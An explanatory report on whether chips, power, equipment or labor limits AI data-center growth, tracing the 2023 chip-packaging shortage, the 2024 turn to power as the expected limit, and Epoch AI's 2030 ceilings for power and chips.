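# Whether chips, power, equipment or labor limits AI data-center growth first

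## What it means for one input to bind

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that train and run AI models. It needs land, electricity, electrical and cooling equipment, construction workers and chips, and analysts disagree about which of these limits how much the industry can build in a year. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says that the shortage moved from chip packaging to power and then back to chips. By contrast, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, an October column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant (2026), quotes a report by analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who wrote that power is short and that manufacturers are making more semiconductors than there are places to put them. The bank's estimate of the US power shortfall through 2028 was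 12 to 25 percent in March (Fortune, 2026) and had grown to around a third by October (Bryant, 2026).

The input that binds limits how fast computing power can grow and determines which policies can change that speed. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This assumes that China can house and power the chips. Power policy is more local. In August Fortune (2026) reported that Virginia's utility regulator had ordered Dominion Energy, a power company, to make large new customers contribute to the cost of the substations and lines that serve only them. Rules like this mostly affect where servers go when chips are scarce, but they affect how many servers run at all when power is scarce. In a power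 shortage, the chips from another factory would sit unused.

### What a data center needs, and in what order

Developers first choose a site, mostly for its power. Its distance from users matters little because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes on the order of 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, according to Epoch AI's guide *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The power can come in stages. The plan for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas generators at the site and connect to the grid later.

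The next requirements are the buildings, the substation, the cooling units and the backup generators. These are harder to provide for AI servers than for an ordinary data center, because a single AI rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times the usual figure, and needs liquid cooling. A campus the size of the one in Abilene takes a few thousand construction workers to build.

The accelerators, chips made for AI computation, go in last. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and a running building, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. According to Bryant, Amazon's managers have said the company usually buys servers "a few months" before a site opens. It has good reason to buy late, since servers and networking account for $26 billion of the roughly $38 billion that a gigawatt (GW) of server capacity costs in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The building, land and utility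 works account for the other $12 billion.

### The minimum rule

An input binds when its shortage sets total output, so that more of any other input would add nothing. The idea assumes a fixed recipe, in which every gigawatt of servers takes a set amount of each input:

capacity added = min(chips, power, equipment, labor)

Each term stands for the gigawatts of servers that the year's supply of that input would support.

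In a hypothetical year, the industry has enough chips for 25 GW of data centers, power for 30 GW, electrical and cooling equipment for 22 GW, and labor for 28 GW. It builds only 22 GW because equipment is the binding constraint. Chips for 3 GW go into storage, and more power wouldn't help because 8 GW is already unused. With equipment for another 2 GW, the industry would build 24 GW. With equipment for another 10 GW, it would build only 25 GW, because chips would become the binding constraint. The most the industry can gain by adding more of the scarcest input alone is the gap between that input and the second-scarcest, which is 3 GW here.

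Real shortages are less rigid than this, mostly because builders can find substitutes. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers can afford up to $3,500 for ship engines, fuel cells and other sources. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. On those numbers, a power shortage would mainly raise costs somewhat. But developers can't always get a permit by spending more. State regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data center that Oracle is to occupy. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle then issued a force majeure notice to protect itself from the cost of delay or cancellation.

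Builders can also use new chips to make up for missing power. Bryant cites a suggestion from the research firm BloombergNEF that operators replace older chips at existing sites with Nvidia's latest models. In the invented year, the 3 GW of stored chips could go into old buildings this way, raising computing power without adding gigawatts.

Supplies carry over between years. If chips for 3 GW are in storage and next year's factories make chips for another 30 GW, the limit rises to 33 GW, and the stored chips could hide a shortage in new production for a while. Chips lose value as better ones arrive, so owners have reason to keep these stocks small. Companies also spend in one year on capacity for later years. Patel says a big part of Google's $180 billion in capital spending for 2026 goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another part goes to data centers for 2027.

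Two inputs can also bind at once. If equipment and labor can each support only 22 GW, more of either alone adds nothing. Different inputs can also bind in different places. If one region has power for 10 GW and workers for 6, while another has power for 4 and workers for 10, the combined totals suggest that 14 GW is possible, but the regions can build only 6 and 4, or 10 GW in all. National totals can therefore show enough of everything while projects stall. The Week's account of October 2026 fits this pattern, listing worker shortages, missing gas turbines, grid limits, permit delays and local opposition.

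### A world market for chips, local markets for power

Buyers can send chips wherever they can run them. Power stays in its region, and labor mostly does too, although contractors can bring in crews for some months. Power can therefore bind in Virginia while chips bind worldwide. If Virginia's grid has no spare capacity, chips that would have gone there go to Texas or Malaysia instead. As long as the world has more powered sites than chips to fill them, chip output limits the total number of servers running. A new transmission line in Virginia would then draw servers from other places without increasing that total.

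Building elsewhere stops working when the local shortage covers most of the market. Patel estimates that over 70 percent of AI data centers are in the United States, so other countries would struggle to make up for a US power shortfall as large as the one Morgan Stanley projects.

Trade rules can split the chip market, so the input that binds could differ between a developer in China and one in Virginia. Under US export controls, Chinese companies depend heavily on Huawei. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory beside the processor) limits Huawei's output first, and that the performance of each chip increasingly limits it toward 2028.

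### Gigawatts of what

Chip analysts, utilities and turbine makers all count in gigawatts, and they count different things. Critical IT capacity is the power that the servers themselves can draw. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Generator nameplate capacity is the rated output of the power plants, which has to be higher again, because plants need maintenance and grids keep a reserve. Patel adds 20 to 30 percent to get from servers to the facility, and says that PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, plans for roughly 20 percent of excess generation. Applied to the 20 GW of servers that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026, those ratios give:

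| Measure | Amount for 20 GW of servers |
|---|---|
| Critical IT capacity | 20 GW |
| Facility power | 24 to 26 GW |
| Generator nameplate capacity | about 29 to 31 GW |

Epoch AI's default ratio of peak facility power to IT power is 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for everyone else. It estimates that the 96 sites in its database have 15.1 GW of IT capacity and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

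Mixing these measures can change which input appears to bind. In the invented year, there was enough power to run 30 GW of servers, which was more than needed. If the 30 GW had been facility power, it would have supported only 23 to 25 GW of servers. If it had been nameplate capacity, it would have supported 19 to 21 GW, and power would have been the binding constraint instead of equipment.

The computing power a site gets from each gigawatt also depends on its chips. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A site's number of H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of one H100, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has the most IT power of any known site, 1,037 megawatts (MW), and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceX owns in Memphis, has less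 power, 946 MW, but 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in China with 170 MW has only 81,000, even fewer per megawatt than New Carlisle.

Computing power per watt is improving quickly. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power had doubled every seven. At those rates, power grows about 2.3 times a year and computing power about 3.3 times. A fixed power supply would therefore slow the growth of computing power but not stop it, as long as chips kept improving.

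Forecasts usually concern capacity added per year, which is easily confused with capacity in place. Epoch AI's 15.1 GW is capacity in place, while Patel's 20 GW is what one country adds in a year. Patel's figure can be larger because Epoch AI's sites hold only an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. If the rest uses power as efficiently, the world has about 33 GW of servers, with a range of 19 to 50 GW across that interval. Requests for power are a much looser measure. Fortune reported in August that one US governor's office had counted more than 474 GW of pending grid connections, about 90 percent of them for data centers.

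### How long each input takes

Lead time is the wait between ordering something and having it in use. Patel says that Amazon has built some data centers in as little as eight months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives under two years from empty land to operation for the largest, and GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reported a range in Epoch AI's data from just over a year to about 3.6 years. The estimates differ partly because they use different start and end points. Musk's first Colossus site took 122 days, but it went into an idle appliance factory, so the shell already existed. A campus that opens its first building after a year may need another year or more to reach a gigawatt.

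Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 essay that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits and other work before construction, and that a major upgrade of an existing one takes about two. Patel argues that chips will be the lasting shortage because data-center developers can respond to a jump in demand within a year or two and chipmakers cannot.

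The lead times are closer for sites that depend on a large new power plant. The same essay puts the lead time for such a plant at two to three years, as long as Patel's figure for a chip factory. A long lead time also doesn't make an input scarce by itself. If chipmakers had ordered enough capacity in 2023, factories would not limit anyone in 2026.

### Will longer lead times slow the growth of computing power?

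Epoch AI's 2025 essay argued that they will, whichever input is short. The returns on AI investment are uncertain, so investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold one, wait until it is running and earning, and then decide on the next. Each step is bigger than the last and runs into slower inputs:

| Computing investment by one AI company | What it has to do | Lead time |
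|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

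Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in a company's total stock of computing power adds about a year of waiting. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing power, and that stock was growing 2.2 times a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits would push that back to around 2035. A company's largest training runs could still keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if it gave them a bigger share of its computing power.

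Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a model is on the market. Developers can seek permits before they have funding, and governments could pay to speed things up. Epoch AI thought none of this would prevent a slowdown, but acknowledged that the effect might be much smaller.

The slowdown has not arrived so far. Patel put OpenAI's capacity at 600 MW at the start of 2025 and 2 GW at the end, and expected at least 6 GW by the end of 2026 and 12 GW a year later. On those figures, capacity more than triples in 2025, roughly triples in 2026 and doubles in 2027. The first two rates are faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from, though Epoch AI counted dollars rather than watts. Investors also seem less hesitant than the argument requires. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, from a study of Anthropic's expansion,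 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Epoch AI's list of record sites, from September 2026, suggests slower growth ahead. It runs from 946 MW in June 2026 to a projected 2,263 MW at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus in May 2028, a doubling about every 18 months instead of every ten months. But the database includes only sites where construction has begun, and a project that breaks ground in early 2027 could still take the record by May 2028. The projected date for at least one site has also moved earlier. The 2025 essay projected that Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would reach more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, and the newer list has it at 1,676 MW by January 2028.

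## 2023: too few packaged chips

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following summer AI companies could not buy enough H100s. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a July report from Patel's research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI lacked the chips to release models that handle both images and text. Memory and packaging limited H100 production, while the factory that made the H100's processor had idle capacity.

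### From wafer to server

An H100 starts at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips for other firms. TSMC prints the processors on silicon wafers with a version of its 5-nanometer process. Each processor covers 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

In 2023, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came almost entirely from the Korean company SK Hynix. A stack of HBM has eight memory dies on top of a control die, with vertical connections running through them. The usual H100 has five working stacks of 16 gigabytes each, plus a piece of blank silicon in a sixth position for support.

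TSMC then joins processor and memory by a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes. TSMC etches holes into a blank wafer, fills them with copper and builds layers of wiring on top. This part, the interposer, has wires but no transistors. TSMC places tested processors and memory stacks on it, melts the solder in an oven to connect them, and fills the gaps with resin. It then turns the wafer over, grinds it to a thickness of about a tenth of a millimeter to expose the copper, and cuts it into separate packages. Each package goes onto a substrate that connects it to a circuit board.

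Server makers such as Supermicro put eight packages into one machine and add ordinary processors, memory, storage and networking. Such a machine cost $300,000 to $380,000 in August 2023, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a post that draws heavily on conversations with cloud executives.

All this takes months even without shortages. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*, which models the chips of 2025, assumes that TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipment. One of Pascal's contacts put the whole process at six months for an H100.

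### Idle wafer lines and full packaging lines

Phones, PCs and ordinary servers sold badly in 2023. TSMC said in July that it expected its revenue to fall by around 10 percent that year (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, July 20, 2023). Processors for AI servers brought in only about 6 percent of that revenue. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC's 5-nanometer lines were running below 70 percent of capacity. Nvidia had no trouble getting more wafers, and it ordered so many that TSMC stored them, almost finished, until it had capacity for the remaining steps.

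The H100 also used little of the industry's silicon. A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 60 processors of that size. According to *AI chip production*, Epoch AI's table of estimated sales, Nvidia sold about a million H100s and H800s (the version for China) in 2023. Those would have taken about 17,000 wafers if every processor had worked, or 34,000 if only half had. Epoch AI estimates a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million comparable wafers for the chips of 2025. Even if the supply in 2023 was half as large, 34,000 wafers would have been only about 2 percent of it.

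Packaging and HBM had no such reserve, because AI chips were already the main use of both and the slump in phones freed up little capacity. SK Hynix had over 95 percent of the market for HBM3, the generation used in most H100s. Samsung expected to ship its own HBM3 in the second half of 2023, and Micron was still making an older generation. In June, TechPowerUp (2023) reported an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that demand for CoWoS had risen almost 50 percent since the start of the year. By September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, was describing a sudden threefold increase in demand, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023).

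SemiAnalysis named CoWoS packaging as the primary limit, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also short. TSMC, which ran the packaging lines and saw the orders, also blamed CoWoS.

### Waits, rationing and resale prices

Liu had confirmed at a meeting in early June that demand for advanced packaging exceeded what TSMC could supply (TechNode, *TSMC accelerates investment in advanced packaging to meet surging demand*, 2023). On the July call, chief executive C. C. Wei said TSMC had no problem making the processors but that CoWoS capacity was very tight. He expected some relief toward the end of 2024 and planned to double CoWoS capacity that year. In September, Shilov's *TSMC* (2023) quoted Liu as saying the company was trying to meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half.

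In August Pascal wrote that Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and that Amazon's was close. A startup that ordered 5,000 might get 2,000 to 4,000 after four or five months and the rest after about six. Waits then reached 8 to 11 months, according to a note by the bank UBS that Tom's Hardware's *Wait times for Nvidia's AI GPUs ease to three to four months* reported in February 2024.

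These waits roughly fit Liu's 80 percent. If a supplier fills 80 percent of each quarter's orders, after a year its backlog equals one quarter's output, which takes three months to clear. Making the chips takes another six months, so a new order takes about nine months in total.

Nvidia raised prices, but not enough to bring demand down to supply, so it also chose who got chips. Pascal reports that Nvidia wanted to know who the end customer was and preferred famous brands and startups with strong pedigrees. Nvidia also seemed to give fewer chips to clouds that were designing rival chips, though Pascal calls this speculation. CoreWeave, a young cloud company in which Nvidia had invested, got more H100s than Google's cloud.

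Because of this rationing, Nvidia's own prices understate the shortage. Pascal put the market price of an H100 card at $30,000 to $32,000, while *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, a news item from the second half of 2023, gave $40,000 to $51,000 for second-hand cards on eBay. Cloud prices also varied widely. One buyer told Pascal that Oracle had quoted close to $4 an hour for an A100, the H100's predecessor, nearly twice Google's quote for the same hardware and commitment.

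NVIDIA (2023) reported data-center revenue of $10.32 billion for the quarter ending July 30, up 141 percent from the quarter before. Yole Group, a market research firm, concluded from the results that supply was not holding the company back much, although it noted the added complexity of packaging and memory. The revenue shows that supply was growing fast, but supply could still have fallen short of demand. Yole Group also pointed out that GPUs took less than 11 percent of processor wafers in 2022, but wafers were plentiful, so that share is not evidence against a packaging shortage.

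A better objection is that companies inflated demand by ordering chips they didn't need yet, for fear of not getting any later. Pascal estimated that the main buyers outside China might want about 432,000 H100s in total, but warned that this counted some chips twice. The estimate was still probably too low, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2023 alone, and new orders still took three to four months the following February.

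### Why few people worried about power

The power needed for these orders was small. CoreWeave's order, for 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, was among the largest, and at 700 watts each the chips would draw at most 28 MW. All the demand on Pascal's list comes to about 300 MW. The AI chips in Epoch AI's table for 2023 add up to 1.1 GW. The table leaves out AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024, but Epoch AI believes their share was under 10 percent. Doubling the figure to allow for the rest of the server, cooling and losses gives a little over 2 GW worldwide. Patel's forecast for 2026 was 20 GW of servers in the United States alone.

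Existing data centers could take most of this. A cloud executive told Pascal that renting space for servers was much easier than building, and cheap, because most of the infrastructure dated from the dot-com boom and its builders had long since paid for it. Power and hosting made up only 10 to 15 percent of the cost of running a cluster. One executive's remark is thin evidence for a whole market, but the orders were small enough to make it believable. Companies were also buying some AI servers in place of ordinary ones. Liu said in July 2023 that AI processors would take sales from ordinary ones as long as cloud companies' budgets stayed fixed. Each ordinary server that a company didn't buy left some power free for an AI server.

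This could not last long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI clusters had been doubling every year, which is an eightfold increase over three years. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips it tracks would have drawn over 10 GW by January 2026, again not counting the rest of the servers and buildings.

### How the shortage eased

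TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS packaging capacity about a year earlier than people had forecast in mid-2023. 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023) relayed reports that the company had capacity for 8,000 wafers a month and would roughly double it by the end of 2024.

| CoWoS wafers a month | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TechPowerUp, forecast of June 2023 | 12,000 | none given |
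| 3D InCites, reported plan of July 2023 | 11,000 | 14,500 to 16,600 |
| Epoch AI, estimate of March 2026 | 13,000 to 16,000 | 35,000 to 40,000 |

One reason was that TSMC already had a building, a packaging plant in Zhunan, Taiwan, that it opened in June 2023 with floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. It mainly needed machines, and it placed rush orders for them. Some equipment for packaging phone chips was idle and could do part of the work, such as plating, grinding and molding. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that Nvidia had qualified additional suppliers for steps such as CoWoS and expected supply to grow every quarter through the next year (MarketBeat, *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). Outside packaging firms were less eager. According to Shilov, a failure at this stage can ruin a package with eight memory stacks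 and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the firms' margins don't cover that risk well.

A chip factory takes longer to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021, and in July 2023 it postponed production there to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. If the H100 had needed a new factory, the shortage would have lasted years. It ended sooner because phone and PC makers had left wafer capacity unused. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes how that spare capacity was gone by 2026, when the CoWoS shortage was easing further but TSMC's newer 3-nanometer wafers had run short.

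By mid-February 2024 the wait for an H100 had fallen to three or four months, according to UBS. That spring a manager at Dell's Taiwan branch put it at 8 to 12 weeks (Klotz, 2024, *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop*). The shortage eased well before TSMC had forecast and close to the time forecast by SemiAnalysis, which expected it to last through the second quarter of 2024.

Factors other than increased packaging may also have eased the shortage. Tom's Hardware suggested that US export rules had left Nvidia with chips it could no longer sell to China. Companies that had bought too many H100s also began to resell them or cut their orders, according to *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* in Tom's Hardware. Developers of the largest models, such as OpenAI, still could not get enough chips.

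### Sixfold growth in a year of shortage

Computing power grew faster in 2023 than in any year since. In a data insight from October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Adding up the chip types in Epoch AI's sales table gives the quarters of the surge:

| Quarter | Computing power sold, in H100-equivalents | Power the chips can draw |
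|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | 0.11 GW |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | 0.13 GW |
| Q2 2023 | 245,000 | 0.21 GW |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 0.31 GW |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 0.41 GW |

The sixfold growth happened during the shortage, so fast growth doesn't mean chips were plentiful. Sales equal the smaller of what buyers want and what suppliers can deliver. In 2023 buyers were waiting for chips, so sales followed supply. The slower growth since 2024 could come from a tighter supply of chips, a lack of places to run them or weaker demand, and we can't tell which from sales figures alone.

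Part of the slowdown came from the timing of Nvidia's chip generations, not from scarcity. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, the number of AI chips Nvidia sold grew only about 2.7-fold. The rest of the growth in the computing power it sold came from replacing the A100 with the H100, which raised the computing power of its average chip about 2.2-fold. By the end of 2023, H100s made up about 90 percent of its AI chip sales, so another jump like that had to wait for the next generation. Juniewicz and You see hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant. They note that it may reflect another lull between generations.

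The surge also started from a very low base. For Nvidia and Google, the two companies the table covers throughout, quarterly sales rose by about 440,000 H100-equivalents over 2023 and by about 990,000 over 2024. The growth rate fell in 2024, but the yearly increase more than doubled, and every added chip needed a place to run. Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker sells it, so a chip in a warehouse waiting for power counts the same as one in use.

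## 2024: power becomes the expected limit

By the spring of 2024 buyers could get H100s within two or three months, and the heads of several AI companies were naming energy as the next shortage. On January 16, at a Bloomberg event in Davos, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that future AI would need an energy breakthrough, such as nuclear fusion or much cheaper solar power and storage, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). In late February, at Bosch's ConnectedWorld conference, Elon Musk predicted a shortage of transformers, which lower the grid's voltage for use in a building, and then one of electricity. *How AI Is Sparking a Change in Power Generation* (Barron's, 2024) quotes him as expecting the electricity shortage "next year". In March he said the electricity shortage was about two years away, according to Liebreich's *Generative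 AI the Power and the Glory*. On April 8 BusinessLIVE (2024) reported him as saying a year or two.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the fullest reasoning in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the chip analyst Patel). He said the GPU shortage was easing and companies would run into energy limits before they stopped wanting to spend. Most data centers, he said, drew 50 to 100 MW, and a big one perhaps 150. Nobody had built a one-gigawatt data center, and nobody would in the next year, because new power plants and transmission lines need permits that take many years. When Patel suggested that a trillion dollars would solve this, Zuckerberg answered that the problem was time.

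On October 30 Satya Nadella told investors that data centers and power had been the short-term constraint, according to Microsoft's transcript. Amy Hood, the company's finance chief, expected growth at Azure, its cloud business, to slow from 33 percent to 31 or 32 percent, mostly because AI capacity was arriving late. This is better evidence than the earlier predictions because Nadella and Hood were explaining sales that Microsoft could not make. Altman, by contrast, was backing two companies developing new kinds of nuclear plants.

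### Full data centers

In 2023 most new AI servers went into existing buildings. TSMC then more than doubled its packaging capacity during 2024, and the forecast relayed by TechPowerUp was for growth of over 70 percent more in 2025. Meanwhile, the share of data-center capacity that was vacant in the main North American markets fell from 3.3 percent in mid-2023 to 2.8 percent a year later, according to the real-estate firm CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2024* (2024). CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H2 2024* (2025) put it at 1.9 percent at the end of 2024, and GlobeSt's *Data center vacancy hits record low despite sharp growth in development* (2025) put it at 1.6 percent by mid-2025.

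Those markets had 6,923 MW at the end of 2024, so about 130 MW stood empty. Musk had said in April that his next model, Grok 3, would need 100,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis's *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, March 13, 2024) puts the critical IT capacity needed for each H100 at 1,389 watts, including its share of the server, storage and network. A cluster of that size would need 139 MW, more than all the vacant capacity, which was also scattered over several cities. JLL's *North America Data Center Report Year-end 2024* (2025) found very few free blocks larger than 5 MW anywhere on the continent. Tenants who wanted any sizable amount waited 24 months on average.

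Much of the older space was also poorly suited to AI. Most rented data centers could supply about 12 kilowatts to a rack, and one server with eight H100s uses 10.2 kilowatts, so operators had to leave racks empty or spread the servers out. Meta stopped work on data centers it had already planned and redesigned them for AI.

Companies therefore needed new, much larger sites. Interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building a site's connection to the grid, can take years for a site of several hundred megawatts. Even building next to a power plant did not remove the problem. Amazon paid $650 million for a campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, with a contract for up to 960 MW. SemiAnalysis expected only the first building, of 48 MW, to open soon, and two utilities were trying to limit Amazon to 300 MW because they thought it was avoiding its share of grid costs.

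Low vacancy shows that powered space was scarce, but not why. CBRE blamed both power constraints and supply-chain delays for longer construction times, so part of what people called a power shortage in 2024 was a shortage of transformers and other equipment. The vacancy figures also cover only rented space, and the largest companies build much of their own. Even so, capacity in these markets grew by 34 percent during the year.

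### SemiAnalysis counts the chips on order

Patel and colleagues forecast power demand from chip shipments. They multiplied the expected number of each type of accelerator by the power needed by the chip and its share of the server, then compared the total with a database of over 3,500 North American data centers. Bank analysts expected Nvidia to ship three million GPUs in 2024, which would need about 4.2 GW, nearly a tenth of the world's data-center capacity. SemiAnalysis thought the real number would be higher.

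SemiAnalysis forecast that critical IT demand worldwide would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, or 25 percent a year, with AI taking about 40 GW. The International Energy Agency had projected 90 terawatt-hours for AI in 2026, an average of only about 10 GW. SemiAnalysis also estimated from its own count of chips that AI computing power was growing 50 to 60 percent a quarter, or about 2.4-fold in six months, rather than tenfold as Musk had said.

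Some researchers distrusted all such forecasts. Latitude Media's *Energy is now the primary bottleneck for AI* reported that internet traffic had grown more than 500-fold over 25 years while data centers' electricity use stayed flat. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on the subject, told the outlet that everyone needed to "calm the heck down". His caution applies best to forecasts that extrapolate from traffic, and less to SemiAnalysis's, which counted machines with known power draw that companies had ordered or were about to order.

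SemiAnalysis's forecast has held up well. Its 40 GW is within the range of 19 to 50 GW that Epoch AI's site data imply for 2026, while the agency's 10 GW is well below that range. But the forecast was based on chip shipments, so it could not show how much power the sites would have. SemiAnalysis expected some companies to run short of data centers in 2024, and subtitled its report "Limited By Datacenters Not Chips".

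### Epoch AI's ceiling for power

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training run in 2030 would take 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations), 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow: power, chips, training data, and the delays that build up as chips pass results to one another. In its estimates, power was the tightest limit, followed by chips.

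Epoch AI first estimated how much power a training run in 2030 would need. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, which required 27 MW at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and losses. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much computation. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double this, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

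Then it estimated how much one American company could get:

| Step | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Capacity of all US data centers in 2024 | 40 GW |
| Capacity in 2030, at 15 percent growth a year | 90 GW |
| Needed in 2030 for everything except AI | 60 GW |
| Left for AI | 30 GW |
| Share of the largest company, 33 percent | 10 GW |
| Part of this used for one training run, 80 percent | 8 GW |

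The 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 45 GW. These figures are for facility power. The 8 GW would come from data centers in several regions, linked by fiber. A single campus could reach 1 to 5 GW.

Getting from gigawatts to FLOP takes one more calculation:

FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Eight gigawatts would run 4.7 million H100s, or enough 2030 chips to provide four times as much total computing power. An H100 peaks at 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and training achieves about 40 percent of that. At the same percentage of peak, the 2030 chips would perform about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in six months, which matches the trend. The full range of estimates was 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

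The estimate is weak in the fourth row of the table. The capacity left for AI is the difference between two large numbers, so small changes in the growth rate change it a lot. Epoch AI considered growth of 10 to 30 percent a year achievable. At 10 percent, AI would get about 11 GW in 2030 instead of 30 GW. It would get about 60 GW at 20 percent and over 130 GW at 30 percent.

In Epoch AI's calculation, companies could afford the power. Building and running gas plants to power every H100 would add about 20 percent to the cost of the chips, and perhaps 40 percent by 2030, as each dollar buys chips that draw more power. Epoch AI worried about slow grid connections, transmission lines that take around ten years to complete, and companies' promises to become carbon neutral. It could not tell how far a determined effort could overcome these obstacles, so it assumed that power would grow no faster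 than utilities and outside analysts were forecasting.

### Epoch AI's ceiling for chips

Epoch AI based its forecast for chips on packaging and memory, the two steps limiting production. TSMC planned to expand its CoWoS packaging by 60 percent a year through 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory to grow by 60 percent a year, and an analyst firm expected output to grow by 45 percent. Epoch AI concluded that AI chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

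Wafers still looked plentiful. The two million H100s expected in 2024 needed about 71,000 wafers, at 28 good processors per wafer, which was only 5 percent of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity. Epoch AI expected the supply of advanced wafers to grow by just 5 to 20 percent a year, but that would still give 10 to 37 million wafers in total by 2030. It assigned about a fifth of these, or 2 to 7 million, to data-center GPUs.

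A simplified version of the model shows how chip output translates into computing power. If output starts at two million H100s in 2024 and grows by 60 percent a year, and each year's chips are 44 percent faster, the rate Epoch AI assumed, then the computing power produced grows 2.3-fold each year. Chips made through 2029 total about 230 million H100-equivalents, and adding those made in 2030 raises the total to about 530 million. If one company can use 26 percent of them in a single run, as in the power calculation, it has 60 to 140 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's full model gave a median of 100 million. The simplified version uses about 3 million wafers, so wafers would become the limit only if supply were near the bottom of the assumed range.

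Dividing the H100's 1,700 watts by four, for the better efficiency of 2030, puts the two ceilings in the same unit:

| For one training run in 2030 | Power | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 8 GW | 100 million H100-equivalents, or about 42 GW |
| 80 percent interval | 2 to 45 GW | 20 to 400 million, or about 8 to 170 GW |
| Largest run, central estimate | about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP |
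| Largest run, interval | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP |

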